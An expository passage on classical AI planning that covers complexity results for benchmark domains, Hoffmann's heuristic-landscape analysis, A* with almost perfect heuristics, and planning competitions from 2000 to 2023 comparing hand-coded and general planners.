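| Pipesworld (pumping oil products through pipelines) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Airport (ground traffic) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

In the five domains of the third row, a program can produce a plan quickly by handling one subgoal at a time. In Zenotravel, for instance, where aircraft carry passengers between cities, a simple program can have an aircraft collect one passenger, fly them to the right city, and then do the same for the next, refuelling when necessary. The plan is wasteful because passengers could have shared flights. Finding the best way to combine their journeys is NP-hard. Helmert derives this from a simpler domain in which a single lift carries passengers between floors.

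This hardness applies to every method, including a program written specifically to find shortest plans for Zenotravel. Part of the time an optimal planner spends on Zenotravel is therefore due to the demand for an optimal plan. Comparing its running time with that of the one-passenger-at-a-time program and attributing the whole difference to generality would be misleading.

The result for Airport is even stronger. Aircraft move along taxiways and must not get too close to each other, and Helmert shows that these rules can reproduce a puzzle in which tokens slide around a network. In some instances, the number of moves in the shortest plan grows exponentially with the size of the airport. Any program, including one written specifically for airports, then needs exponential time just to write the plan down. These layouts are specially constructed, though, and FF did fairly well on the Airport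 tasks in the competition.

PSR is the opposite case. Part of an electricity network is faulty, and the planner has to open and close switches so that power reaches every line that can safely have it. Helmert proves that a short procedure finds an optimal plan:

1. If the supply is already as it should be, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, wait for the circuit breakers that feed faulty lines to open.
3. Open every switch that connects a faulty line to a line that could have power.
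4. Close other switches or breakers one at a time, always choosing one that supplies at least one more line and does not touch a faulty line.

The procedure works because each switch joins at most two lines. If switches could join more, finding the shortest plan would be NP-hard. The domain as it stands requires no search, yet Helmert reports that PSR was very challenging for the leading planners of the time. Since the problem itself is easy, the difficulty came from the planners' methods or from the problem's PDDL description.

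### Hills and flat ground in 30 domains

A fast method for PSR does not help a general planner that has not been given it. To see what a planner can achieve with its own heuristic, Hoffmann analysed 30 domains, including all those from the first four competitions. The analysis covers only solvable tasks and treats the states of a task as a landscape in which each state's height is its *h*+ value. A search that always moves downhill can meet three kinds of obstacle in this landscape.

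The most serious obstacle to search is a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached. If even the relaxed task, which ignores delete effects, has no solution from that state, *h*+ is infinite and the planner can discard the state. At an *unrecognized* dead end, *h*+ is finite, so the planner may spend a long time searching beyond it.

The other two obstacles, benches and local minima, are flat regions. An *exit* is a state from which a single action leads to a lower heuristic value. On a *bench*, the search can reach an exit with the same value by moving only through states with that value. In a *local minimum*, it has to pass through states with higher values first. The *exit distance* of a state is the number of actions to the nearest exit with the same value. The delivery example starts on a bench with an exit distance of 1, because driving the truck to B leaves *h*+ unchanged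 and loading the parcel there lowers it.

Hoffmann proved that 24 of the 30 domains have no unrecognized dead ends. Of those 24, 17 have a constant limit on the exit distance from local minima, regardless of task size, and 13 of these 17 have no local minima at all. Twelve of the 17 also have a constant limit on the exit distance from benches.

| Properties under *h*+ | Domains | FF's performance |
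|---|---|---|
| No unrecognized dead ends, limited exit distances from local minima and benches | Dining Philosophers, Ferry, Gripper, Logistics, two Miconic lift domains, Movie, Satellite, Schedule, Simple-TSP, Tireworld, Zenotravel | excellent in all but Dining Philosophers |
| As above, but no limit for benches | Blocksworld without an arm, Briefcaseworld, Fridge, Grid, Towers of Hanoi | good, but less so on large tasks |
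| No unrecognized dead ends, no limit for local minima | Blocksworld with an arm, Depots, Driverlog, Optical Telegraph, Pipesworld, PSR, Rovers | poor, except on the competition's Rovers tasks |
| Unrecognized dead ends | Airport, Assembly, Freecell, a third Miconic domain, Mprime, Mystery | mixed |

These limits bound each search that enforced hill-climbing makes. In Logistics the exit distance is at most 1, so if each state has 100 applicable actions, FF examines at most 10,100 states before it finds one with a lower *h*+. Each search lowers *h*+ by at least 1, so a task with an initial value of 200 requires at most about two million evaluations. FF's search therefore takes polynomial time in all 12 domains of the first row, if it has the exact values of *h*+.

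Polynomial time can still be far too long. For Dining Philosophers, Hoffmann could prove only that the exit distance is at most 31. With 100 applicable actions in each state, that bound would allow a search to examine about 100^32 states before finding a single improvement.

### Why deliveries are easy and towers are not

Most of Hoffmann's proofs show how a state's relaxed plan changes along an optimal plan. In the simplest case, the first action of an optimal plan always belongs to some shortest relaxed plan and can be undone by another action.

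Let *a* be this first action, *s* the current state and *s*′ the state after *a*. A shortest relaxed plan for *s* can begin with *a*, because acting early never does harm in the relaxed task. Replacing *a* in this plan with the action that undoes it gives a relaxed plan for *s*′ of the same length, since the undoing action restores everything that *a* deleted. So *h*+(*s*′) is no greater than *h*+(*s*).

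In the delivery example, *a* is the drive from A to B. After the truck has actually made this drive, the drive back to A replaces it in the relaxed plan. The plan still has four actions because the relaxed truck remains at B even after driving back. The same argument applies to every later step, so *h*+ never rises along an optimal plan and eventually reaches 0. Since such a path to the goal always exists, there are no local minima.

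To bound the exit distance from benches, Hoffmann looks for actions that must lower *h*+. Once the parcel is in the truck, it no longer needs to be at B, so the relaxed plan can drop the loading action without replacing it and becomes one action shorter. Unloading at the destination has the same effect. The exit distance is therefore limited by the number of moves before the next loading or unloading, which is at most one in Logistics but can grow with the size of a road map.

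The first condition fails in the version of Blocksworld with a robot arm. Suppose block B is on block A, the arm is holding block C, and the goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The arm must put C down before it can move B. But the shortest relaxed plan stacks C on B, then lifts B as if nothing were on top of it and puts it on the table. That takes three actions, so *h*+ is 3. Putting C down, the correct move, raises *h*+ to 4. Stacking C on B leaves it at 3, but then the only possible action is to pick C up again.

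Adding blocks can make the uphill stretch arbitrarily long. To rebuild a tower of *n* blocks on top of another block, the arm has to dismantle the whole tower before *h*+ falls below its initial value. Blocksworld without an arm, where each block moves directly from place to place, has no local minima, and FF is much more efficient there. The puzzle is nearly the same, although plans in the version without an arm are half as long. A general planner's performance can thus depend heavily on how the domain is described.

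In Mystery, trucks use fuel that cannot be replenished. A relaxed plan never uses up fuel, so *h*+ may indicate a short route to the goal even when the trucks can no longer reach it.

Hoffmann's and Helmert's tables together show where a general planner is at a disadvantage. Seven domains have no unrecognized dead ends but unlimited local minima. One of them, Pipesworld, is NP-hard, so a specialized program would struggle with it too. The other six can be solved in polynomial time by programs written for them, a guarantee that FF's search lacks even with exact values of *h*+. FF may still succeed without that guarantee, and the competition's Rovers tasks rarely involved the worst cases. In the remaining five domains, however, FF has had some of its greatest difficulties.

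### From exact values to FF's estimate

The polynomial-time result depends on exact values of *h*+, which are NP-hard to compute. Helmert's thesis describes FF as provably polynomial in many benchmark domains, but Hoffmann proved this only for an idealized FF. The real planner instead uses the length of whatever relaxed plan it finds, which may not be the shortest.

The difference between FF's relaxed plan and a shortest one does not matter for detecting dead ends, because FF finds a relaxed plan whenever one exists. But their lengths can differ considerably. Suppose *n* parcels and *n* trucks are at one place and all the parcels must go to another. A shortest relaxed plan uses one truck and has 2*n* + 1 actions, while FF may use a different truck for each parcel and produce a plan with 3*n* actions. The only domains in which Hoffmann could easily show that the two lengths always agree are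 Simple-TSP, Movie and one of the Miconic domains.

For other domains the evidence is experimental. Hoffmann generated random tasks in 20 domains, took 100 random states from each task, and tested whether the good properties of *h*+ carried over to FF's estimate. One test was whether a state lay in a *valley*, from which every route to the goal involves a rise in the estimate. Of the 13 domains without local minima under *h*+, 11 had almost no such states. The tasks in those 11 domains formed 230 groups by size, of which 220 had no valley states in the sample and the worst had 5%. The exceptions were Grid, where up to 62.4% of the sampled states were in valleys, and Towers of Hanoi, where up to 100% were. In the domains with limited benches, only one sampled state had an exit distance above the limit for *h*+. Random samples can miss rare bad states, but the results agree well with FF's actual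 performance.

They do not cover FF's other shortcuts. Briefcaseworld has no local minima under *h*+, yet the restriction to helpful actions removes every solution there.

The 12 easiest domains would also look easy with a much cruder heuristic, the number of goals not yet achieved. Hoffmann noticed that in each of them, a constant number of actions is enough to achieve one more goal. In Logistics the number is 12: four to get a package to its local airport, four for the flight and four in the destination city. The polynomial-time guarantee therefore depends as much on the simplicity of these domains as on *h*+. In practice *h*+ still makes an enormous difference, because with 100 applicable actions, searching two steps ahead involves about 10^4 states, and twelve steps about 10^24. In *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*, Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues likewise attribute much of the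 success of such planners to structural similarities among the older test domains.

It is unknown how far this kind of easiness extends. Hoffmann constructed an NP-hard domain without local minima, but its benches had no limit. Whether an NP-hard domain can have constant limits on both local minima and benches was an open question, and Hoffmann guessed that such a domain exists.

### Optimal search with an almost perfect heuristic

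A better heuristic can be surprisingly little help in finding optimal plans. The standard method is A\*, which is LAMA's weighted A\* with a weight of 1, so it ranks states by *f* = *g* + *h*. If *h* never overestimates, the first plan that A\* returns is optimal. Before returning it, A\* must *expand* (generate all successors of) every state whose *f* is below the optimal cost, because any of those states might lead to a lower-cost plan.

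*How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) calculates how many such states there are if the heuristic is always *c* steps too low (or 0 when the goal is closer than that). An earlier theorem suggested that the number should grow only linearly with plan length, but it assumed a single goal state and only one path to each state. In planning, many sequences of actions usually lead to the same state.

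In Gripper, the domain of the ball-carrying robot, Helmert and Röger obtained these numbers for even numbers of balls:

| Balls | Length of optimal plan | States expanded, *c* = 1 | States expanded, *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 12 | 35 | 188,413 | 376,806 |
| 16 | 47 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

With 16 balls and an error of 3, A\* expands all but 34 of the reachable states, so it does no better than breadth-first search. This happens because the robot can take the balls in any order. There are 12,870 ways to choose which eight balls it moves first, all of which are part of optimal plans. For a state on an optimal plan, *g* plus the true remaining distance equals the optimal plan length. If the heuristic is one step too low, *f* is one below that length, and A\* has to expand the state.

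The effect also occurs without many identical objects. In one family of Blocksworld tasks, the goal is to move the top block of a single tower to the bottom and keep the other blocks in order. With a heuristic error of 1, A\* must expand 17,045 states for ten blocks and 103,071,652 for fifteen. Computations on competition tasks confirmed the exponential growth in Gripper and the Miconic domains. The data for Logistics and other Blocksworld tasks suggested a similar trend but were less conclusive.

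Real heuristics are much less accurate than one with a constant error. In those domains from the first four planning competitions where finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, a polynomial-time heuristic with a constant error would imply that P = NP. *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains* (Helmert and Mattmüller, 2008) found that *h*+ usually remains proportional to the true cost in the domains it examined. That is good for a general heuristic, but the error still grows with plan length.

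Gripper is easy, since the robot only has to carry two balls on each trip. FF, which does not have to prove that its plan is the shortest, solves all 20 competition tasks in a few milliseconds. Two leading optimal planners of 2008 solved no more than eight, and breadth-first search also solved those eight quickly.

The result applies to A\* and similar algorithms that rely only on expanding states and on a heuristic that never overestimates. It does not apply to planners that translate the task into a satisfiability problem, or to those that recognize *symmetry*, meaning that some objects are interchangeable. A planner that treats all the balls as equivalent can solve arbitrarily large Gripper tasks optimally in low-order polynomial time. Anyone writing a program for Gripper would count the balls in each room without naming them, but a general planner receives the names in its input and has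 to detect that they make no difference.

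## Planners with hand-written domain knowledge in the 2000 and 2002 competitions

It is easy to see that the robot in the Gripper domain should not leave a room empty-handed while there are still balls to move from it. The planning competitions of 2000 and 2002 had separate tracks in which teams could give their planners this kind of knowledge. These hand-coded planners kept a general search engine, but *Planning Systems and the IPC* (Torralba and Croitoru, 2018) explains that developers could supply an additional file with any content they liked for each planning task. The fully automated planners had only the PDDL description. The two contests therefore give some idea of how much a general planner loses without domain knowledge, although the organisers did not design them to test this.

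### What the experts wrote

TLPlan and TALplanner search forward from the initial state and abandon any branch that breaks a control rule. People write these rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on sequences of states, such as "if this is true now, that must be true in the next state".

Doherty and Kvarnström (2000), in *TALplanner*, give three rules for a version of Gripper in which the robot has only one gripper:

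- If the robot is carrying an object that belongs in the current room, it must not leave the room yet.
- If the gripper is empty and some object in the room belongs in another room, the robot must not leave either.
- The robot may pick up an object only if the goal requires that object to be in another room.

Suppose two balls are in room A with the robot, and both belong in room B. The robot could pick up either ball or leave, but the second rule forbids leaving. Once it holds a ball, it can go to B or put the ball down, but putting it down would return to an earlier state, which TALplanner can detect with a separate check. In B, the first rule makes the robot put the ball down and the third stops it from picking the ball up again, so it goes back for the other one. The only real choice is which ball to take first, and either order gives a seven-step plan.

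With rules like these, a planner can use depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails. Doherty and Kvarnström attribute TALplanner's speed to its compact rules and a preprocessing step, not to its search algorithm. The preprocessing step turns many of the rules into extra preconditions of actions, so the planner never tries a forbidden action. This step normally takes between 10 and 100 milliseconds.

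The three rules refer to the goal, so they work for any number of balls and any assignment of balls to rooms. But the third rule, like the harbour rule about cranes, would make it impossible to reach a goal of holding an object.

SHOP2 relies on hand-written methods instead of control rules. In *SHOP2*, Nau, Au and colleagues describe a planner that takes a partially ordered set of tasks instead of a goal condition and breaks the tasks down until only executable actions remain. In the delivery example, a method for "deliver the parcel to C" could be to drive the truck to the parcel, load the parcel, drive to C and unload it. The full input could be "deliver the parcel to C, then take the truck to A". The person who wrote this input has already decided that the truck should return to A last, whereas FF has to find that order during planning.

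SHOP2 generates the steps of a plan in the order they will be executed, so the current state is always available to it. According to Nau, Au and colleagues (2003), this makes it easy to give the planner a very expressive input language. Long and Fox mention that SHOP2's methods can include numerical calculations and calls to external programs. An expert can therefore write almost any algorithm into the domain file, and SHOP2 is then hard to distinguish from a domain-specific solver.

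### The 2000 contest

Fahiem Bacchus, one of the creators of TLPlan, organised the 2000 competition and kept TLPlan out of it to avoid a conflict of interest. According to ICAPS, the conference series that hosts the contests, planners had up to 30 minutes of computing time per problem, mostly on a 500 MHz Pentium III. The timings below come from the WITAS Project's *TALPlanner Wins First Prize at AIPS Planning Competition*, an account from Linköping University, where TALplanner was developed.

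The most informative entrant was System R, a logic-based planner by Fangzhen Lin, because it competed in both tracks. In Blocksworld the results were:

| Planner | Added knowledge | Blocks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| System R | no | 50 | 1,000 seconds |
| System R | yes | 500 | about 90 seconds |
| TALplanner | yes | 500 | little over 1 second |

With added knowledge, System R handled ten times as many blocks in less than a tenth of the time. The speedup on the same 50 blocks would depend on how the running time with added knowledge grows with the number of blocks. If it grew linearly, 50 blocks would take 9 seconds, about 110 times as fast as without the knowledge. If it grew quadratically, they would take 0.9 seconds, about 1,100 times as fast.

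Among the general planners, only System R scaled up consistently to 50 blocks. But human knowledge should help more than usual in Blocksworld, because a simple procedure solves it without search and the version with a robot arm has local minima of unlimited size under *h*+.

In Logistics, TALplanner consistently solved problems with around 100 packages in less than a second, while System R and SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, took at least 500 times as long. All three planners had hand-written domain knowledge, so this gap reflects differences in their rules, search methods and programming, not the value of having such knowledge. SHOP's plans were somewhat shorter than TALplanner's.

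The most realistic domain was a lift controller that had to respect individual passengers' special requirements and carry at most six people at a time. Only two planners attempted it. PropPlan, a general planner, needed 1,000 seconds for problems with 20 items. TALplanner, which used hand-written rules, solved problems with up to 60 items, usually in less than a second, though a few took more than ten seconds and one more than 100. Here too, the two planners differed in much more than whether they used rules.

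In the card game Freecell, the planners with hand-written knowledge failed on some problems and produced very long plans for others, and the general planners were just as erratic. Helmert's proof that Freecell is NP-complete makes these results less surprising. Unless P = NP, nobody can write rules that lead a planner quickly to a solution in every solvable Freecell game, whereas such rules exist for Blocksworld.

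The organiser's report, *The Role of Logic in Planning* (Bacchus, 2000), supports the main result. Bacchus calls TALplanner "by far the fastest planner in the competition" and expects that it would have beaten TLPlan too, but gives no timings. Bacchus also considers a direct comparison with the automated planners unfair because only one group received extra information. Bacchus had spent years promoting control rules, so neither this account nor the Linköping one is neutral. The Linköping account wrongly places the conference in Toronto instead of Breckenridge, Colorado, and mentions four hand-coded planners where Torralba and Croitoru count eight. These discrepancies don't cast much doubt on differences as large as those in Blocksworld, but the exact size of those differences is uncertain.

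The gap was also changing quickly. Bacchus (2001) reports in *AIPS 2000 Planning Competition* that some planners in the contest were orders of magnitude faster than those of 1998, when every entrant was fully automated. Torralba and Croitoru attribute the improvement in automated planning to heuristic search, particularly FF. The same comparison two years earlier would have made general planning look far worse, even though experts would have known about as much about Blocksworld.

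### Problems solved in 2002

The 2002 competition had three hand-coded planners and eleven general ones. These are the results of the six that solved the most problems:

| Planner | Type | Solved | Attempted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | hand-coded | 899 | 904 | 99% |
| TLPlan | hand-coded | 894 | 894 | 100% |
| TALplanner | hand-coded | 610 | 610 | 100% |
| LPG | general | 372 | 428 | 87% |
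| MIPS | general | 331 | 508 | 65% |
| FF | general | 237 | 284 | 83% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the planners attempted different problems. Hand-coded planners had 904 problems and general planners had 508, and teams could choose which tracks to enter. FF did not attempt problems in which actions have durations, and TALplanner did not attempt those with numerical quantities.

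The hand-coded planners had many larger problems to solve, but they also avoided two domains, Freecell and Settlers. In Settlers, a planner has to gather raw materials and use them to construct buildings and vehicles. PDDL had no convenient way to name objects created during a plan, so the problem files listed unused names in advance, and most planners had to consider every way of assigning them. Together, the general planners solved only six of the 20 Settlers problems. FF attempted all 20, so at least 14 of its 47 failures were in a domain that no hand-coded planner attempted. Without Settlers, FF's success rate would have been about 88%.

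FF also attempted 76 of the larger problems meant for hand-coded planners and solved 70 of them (92%), according to the results that ICAPS published. This was a higher success rate than it achieved on the standard set. Long and Fox, who organised the contest, write that the large problems were beyond the capabilities of any fully automated planner. Their own table contradicts this as a general statement, though it may be true of many large problems that FF did not attempt.

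The contradiction matters because Long and Fox did not statistically test how the two groups' running times grew with problem difficulty. They thought the raw data clearly showed that the hand-coded planners scaled better. That may well be correct, especially for planners other than FF, but the claim that the large problems were out of reach is weak support for it.

### Speed on the same problems

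Long and Fox compared the best planners from each of the two groups on problems that both groups had attempted. The problems had four levels: plain STRIPS, problems with numerical quantities such as fuel, problems with fixed action durations, and problems where durations depended on circumstances such as distance. Each level had 102 smaller problems in five domains.

Long and Fox began with the Wilcoxon test, which checks whether one planner is consistently better than another. The test ranks the problems by the size of the difference between the two planners, with rank 1 for the smallest. Each planner's score is the sum of the ranks of the problems it won. In their example with ten problems, planner A wins the seven with the smallest differences and planner B wins the other three. A gets 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 points and B gets 8 + 9 + 10 = 27, so neither is consistently better. A planner that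 fails to solve a problem is treated as infinitely slow on it, so that problem gets one of the largest ranks.

The hand-coded planners were consistently faster. TLPlan beat FF on the STRIPS problems, and one of the hand-coded planners beat LPG at each of the four levels. All these results were significant at the 0.001 level, but the Wilcoxon test does not measure how large the differences are. A planner that always wins by a hundredth of a second could get the same result as one that always wins by an hour.

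To measure the advantage, Long and Fox divided each planner's time on a problem by the average time of the two planners being compared, then averaged the results over the problems both had solved. Two equally fast planners would each score 1. On the STRIPS problems, TLPlan scored 0.55 and FF scored 1.45, a ratio of about 2.6.

FF was not necessarily 2.6 times as slow on every problem. If it had been ten times as slow on half of them and equally fast on the rest, the scores would have been 0.59 and 1.41. The comparison also gives too much weight to easier problems, because it leaves out those that one planner failed to solve.

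The difference is still surprisingly small given the results of 2000. The organisers wrote in their notes on how they chose the winners that differences in implementation could easily account for a factor of ten in speed. By that standard, nobody could confidently attribute FF's disadvantage on these problems to its lack of domain knowledge.

On problems with durations, TLPlan scored 0.1 and LPG 1.9, a ratio of about 19. However, Long and Fox used LPG's results from a setting that favoured plan quality over speed. In this setting, LPG kept searching for better plans after finding its first, in some cases for minutes, and its times include that extra search. The ratio therefore probably exaggerates the effect of missing knowledge.

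Long and Fox also noticed that in several STRIPS domains, the control knowledge, usually described as written by experts, appeared to prune no more states than a heuristic like FF's would have. They could not explain why TLPlan was still faster and left the question to other researchers.

One possible explanation is that rules save work on each state instead of reducing the number of states. Bacchus pointed out after the 2000 contest that FF computes its guidance while solving a problem, whereas TALplanner receives its knowledge in advance and only evaluates formulas. Computing a relaxed plan for each state, as FF does, takes more computation than checking a few conditions. If this is the main reason for the difference in those domains, FF is like planner P from the opening example, which was slower by a moderate factor but could still solve large problems. System R's results in Blocksworld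 look more like those of planner Q, whose running time grew much faster. Nobody tested either explanation in the competitions.

The choice of problems may also have made the gap look smaller. In Hoffmann's analysis, Depots, Driverlog and Rovers have local minima of unlimited size, yet for several general planners at least one of these domains was easy in 2002. Rovers, for example, was significantly easier than other STRIPS problems for two of the six general planners tested, and hard for one. Long and Fox suspect that the competition unintentionally used instances from the easy end of the range. Harder instances of the same domains could have shown a much greater advantage for the experts' rules.

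### Plan quality

Hand-written knowledge did not consistently lead to better plans:

| Problems | Measure of quality | Planners compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | number of steps | TLPlan and FF | no significant difference |
| STRIPS | length when actions can run in parallel | TALplanner and LPG | TALplanner better |
| Numerical quantities | set for each problem | SHOP2 and LPG | no significant difference |
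| Fixed durations | total duration | TLPlan and LPG | LPG better |
| Variable durations | total duration | TLPlan and LPG | no significant difference |

The largest difference was in parallel plans, where TALplanner's average score was 0.84 and LPG's was 1.16 (lower is better), so LPG's plans were roughly 38% longer. On problems with fixed durations, LPG scored 0.94 and TLPlan 1.06, so TLPlan's plans were about 13% worse.

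The results depend partly on what the experts chose to work on. One competitor told the organisers that the team could have improved its results with more preparation time, by optimising for the measures specified in the problems instead of concentrating on total duration. A rule that leads quickly to an acceptable plan can also exclude better ones. LPG, by contrast, used its extra time to search for improvements.

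These comparisons leave out the two most complicated tracks, which had too few results for the statistical tests. One contained Satellite problems in which the plan had to fit observations into limited data stores and finish as early as possible. TLPlan generally produced the best plans there. LPG had some good results on the smaller problems, but on several others the general planners' plans took far longer than the best known ones.

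### When the score is not part of the goal

The other excluded track had an even clearer winner. Its Satellite problems had almost trivial goals, which usually required only that each satellite point at a particular target at the end. The organisers scored the plans by a separate *metric*, the amount of data that the satellites collected. A plan that only turned the satellites in the right direction was valid but scored nothing because it collected no data.

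Two general planners, FF and MIPS, and two hand-coded planners, TLPlan and SHOP2, attempted the 20 problems, and all four produced valid plans for every one. FF found short plans that achieved the stated goals but collected no data. MIPS collected some, but only after its developers had made careful adjustments. TLPlan and SHOP2 collected far more, with similar results. Long and Fox infer from this similarity that either both were near the optimum or their developers had used similar heuristics.

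Running times were similarly misleading. Long and Fox used them to judge how difficult each problem was for each planner, and the data-collection problems ranked among the easiest for FF and MIPS but among the hardest for TLPlan. FF finished them quickly because it did almost none of the work they were meant to require.

In the STRIPS version of the satellite domain, where the goal lists the required observations, the problems were significantly easier for FF than the competition's problems as a whole. FF's difficulty elsewhere in the domain came from how the organisers had expressed what they wanted. FF's relaxed plans start from the facts in the goal condition. If no observation appears there, and no goal fact depends on one, no relaxed plan contains an observation, so the heuristic gives the planner no reason to make any. FF's competition version was also set up for speed, which further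 favoured short plans.

The experts who wrote rules for TLPlan and SHOP2 could read the metric, understand that the satellites should take pictures, and in effect supply the missing subgoals. Long and Fox say the real challenge of the track is that a planner has to construct sensible data-collection goals for itself. They consider this realistic because people often care less about the exact final state than about what happens on the way to it.

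FF could therefore accept any goal but not optimize every objective that could be written in PDDL, the competition's language. PDDL could express "collect as much data as possible", for example, but FF's search did not use that information. More computing time would not have helped, because FF had already found a plan that achieved the goal.

### Measuring the planner or its author

After the 2002 contest, planning researchers became disenchanted with the hand-coded track. Torralba and Croitoru sum up the complaint as "What are we evaluating here?" and quote the researcher Subbarao Kambhampati's joke, "Download SHOP2 here, download a Dana Nau here." SHOP2's results depended on the skill of Nau's team, which does not come with the download. Torralba and Croitoru regard hand-coded planning as programming, so a fair contest would have to measure how effectively people can program in each planner's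 language.

Long and Fox accept much of this criticism. They write that when a hand-coded planner does well, the contributions of the planning system, its architecture and the rules cannot be separated. On the larger STRIPS problems, for example, TALplanner scored 0.24 for speed and SHOP2 scored 1.76, but these scores don't show whether TALplanner had the better search engine or the better rules.

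Giving two planners the same rules would remove part of this uncertainty. Doherty and Kvarnström gave an early version of TALplanner the same control formulas as TLPlan, and it was faster than TLPlan on problems from the 1998 competition, so the engine can make a difference even when the knowledge is identical. System R's two entries in 2000 come closer to testing the effect of different knowledge on the same planner, but the published comparison covers only one domain and two problem sizes.

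The objection weakens a ranking of hand-coded planners more than it weakens a comparison between them and general planners. A comparison meant to show what a general planner loses without an expert's help should include the expert's contribution. But it should also account for the effort behind that contribution, and the organisers had no measure of it. They could have limited the time allowed, but a team of five experienced people can do much more in a week than one beginner.

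The available records suggest that hand-coding took considerable effort. The organisers released the problems over two months, during which the hand-coding teams had to study each domain, think of possible rules, and test them in what Long and Fox call "intense sessions". At least one competitor believed that the results would have been significantly worse with less time.

Hand-written knowledge also has to be correct. Waisbrot points out in *Hybrid techniques for classical planning* that a careless mistake in a domain description affects the planner's performance on every problem in that domain. The knowledge also does not transfer easily. Waisbrot's example is PaintWall, a domain with the same structure as Depots but different facts and actions. A planner that does well in Depots will do just as well in PaintWall without changes, but a person would probably not notice the similarity and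 would write a new set of rules.

Whether writing the rules is worthwhile depends on how often people use them and how much time each use saves. If an expert needs 40 hours to write them, rules that save one second per problem recover that time after 144,000 problems, and rules that save 15 minutes recover it after 160. If a general planner cannot solve the problem at all, as with the 500-block problems in the 2000 competition, the rules may be worth writing for a single use.

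## How evenly general planners perform across domains

A general planner can do well in one domain and fail almost completely in another, and an average over several domains hides this. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) tested 29 general planners that had placed well in the competitions from 1998 to 2023. They repaired code that no longer worked and ran every planner on the same modern machines.

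### Planners from 1998 to 2023 on the same problems

The test used 42 domains, drawn from every competition between 1998 and 2018. Many of the original instances are too easy for current planners, so Lequen and colleagues used rescaled sets with harder instances. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per instance. The score was coverage, the only measure that every team had tried to improve under its own competition's rules.

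The three planners from 1998 solved about 40 instances each. FF, from 2000, solved 537, and no planner beat that total until LAMA in 2008, with 644. Each later competition produced a new leader: the 2011 version of LAMA (781), Mercury in 2014 (819), Saarplan in 2018 (926) and Levitron in 2023 (953).

The results for four of the planners, grouped by the year in which the domains first appeared, are much less regular:

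| Domains from | System R (2000) | FF (2000) | LAMA (2011) | Levitron (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 30 | 68 | 63 | 82 |
| 2000 | 61 | 62 | 79 | 85 |
| 2002 | 62 | 95 | 102 | 116 |
| 2004 | 0 | 37 | 66 | 88 |
| 2006 | 60 | 40 | 62 | 69 |
| 2008 | 42 | 119 | 130 | 145 |
| 2011 | 11 | 48 | 122 | 144 |
| 2014 | 3 | 15 | 67 | 108 |
| 2018 | 0 | 53 | 90 | 116 |
| Total | 269 | 537 | 781 | 953 |

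FF solved 83% as many instances as Levitron in the 1998 domains but only 14% as many in the 2014 domains. In the 1998 domains, it even did slightly better than the 2011 version of LAMA, which uses a variant of FF's heuristic.

System R, which tries to achieve one goal at a time, is even more uneven. It solved all 30 instances of Scanalyzer, a domain from 2008, while almost no other planner solved more than 20, and most planners from 2023 did not. Its scores of 30, 61, 62 and 60 in four of the groups suggest that it solved nearly everything in a few domains and very little in the rest. SimPlanner, from 2002, is a similar outlier in Satellite, where it solved about twice as many instances as recent planners did, although its total over all domains was only 241. Lequen and colleagues leave the reasons for such differences to future research.

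Even the planners with the best overall results lead in only a minority of domains. Levitron had the highest coverage, alone or tied, in 14 of the 42 domains, and Saarplan in 17, more than any other planner. System R had less than a third of Levitron's total coverage but came first or tied for first in eight domains.

The steady rise in the totals probably overstates the progress on unfamiliar problems. Teams that entered in 2023 could have studied all 42 domains while developing their planners, whereas most of those domains did not exist when Hoffmann wrote FF. Levitron's lead over FF is 28% in the domains from 1998 and 2000 and 93% in the later ones. Some of that difference could come from developers fitting their planners to known tests, though the later domains may just suit FF's method less well.

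### LAMA against newer planners in 2023

The 2023 competition is a partial check on this, because its classical track used seven new domains. The organisers included the 2011 version of LAMA only as a baseline that could not win a prize, but just three competitors scored higher in the satisficing track, which rewards low-cost plans. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes LAMA's result as surprising.

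| Domain | Best score by any planner | Scorpion Maidu (winner) | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding | 9.7 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| Labyrinth | 14.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Quantum circuit layout | 19.7 | 19.6 | 17.9 |
| Recharging robots | 14.0 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Ricochet Robots | 15.3 | 11.4 | 9.8 |
| Rubik's Cube | 14.2 | 14.2 | 12.2 |
| Slitherlink | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Total | 93.0 | 71.9 | 68.8 |

The three planners that had higher total scores than LAMA all scored zero on Labyrinth, a maze that changes between the agent's moves. The planner that scored 14.1 there had only the 18th-highest total and scored zero on quantum circuits. Choosing the best planner for each domain would have earned 93 points, and no single planner came close to that.

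In the agile track, a planner received a full point for solving a task within a second, and 1 − log(*T*)/log(300) points for solving it in *T* seconds, up to a limit of five minutes. A solution after about 17 seconds was worth half a point. No competitor scored higher than LAMA. The official winner, DecStar, matched LAMA's 40.3 points to one decimal place. It did not have the best score in any domain but won by doing fairly well in most of them.

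Levitron solved 22% more instances than the 2011 version of LAMA in the museum's older domains, but its 2023 satisficing score was only 4% higher than LAMA's. The two scores measure different things and seven domains are a small sample, so the difference is weak evidence that planners have been fitted to old tests. Still, LAMA would hardly have done so well after twelve years if newer planners had become much better at unfamiliar problems in general. Taitler and colleagues warn that the chosen domains do not represent all possible tasks, and that the winners' methods are not necessarily better than the others.

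The way the organisers described a domain also affected how well planners performed. Every domain also had an automatically generated version without certain advanced PDDL features, and each planner's better result counted. Very few planners solved any problems in the original version of Slitherlink, a logic puzzle, but planners did much better on the version whose goal did not require any fact to be false.

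### Why portfolios do well

One way to cope with methods' uneven performance across domains is to use several of them. A *portfolio* either divides the available time between different planners or examines the task and chooses one. Developers described 25 of the 65 entries in the 2023 classical tracks as portfolios, including the winners of the satisficing and optimal tracks.

A portfolio loses little by dividing its time among planners, because a planner that solves a task often does so early. In Richter and Westphal's figures for the 2008 competition, LAMA kept 96% of its score when its time fell from 30 minutes to three. If other planners behaved the same way, a portfolio could run ten of them for three minutes each, losing little of what each could do alone and gaining every task that only one of them can solve.

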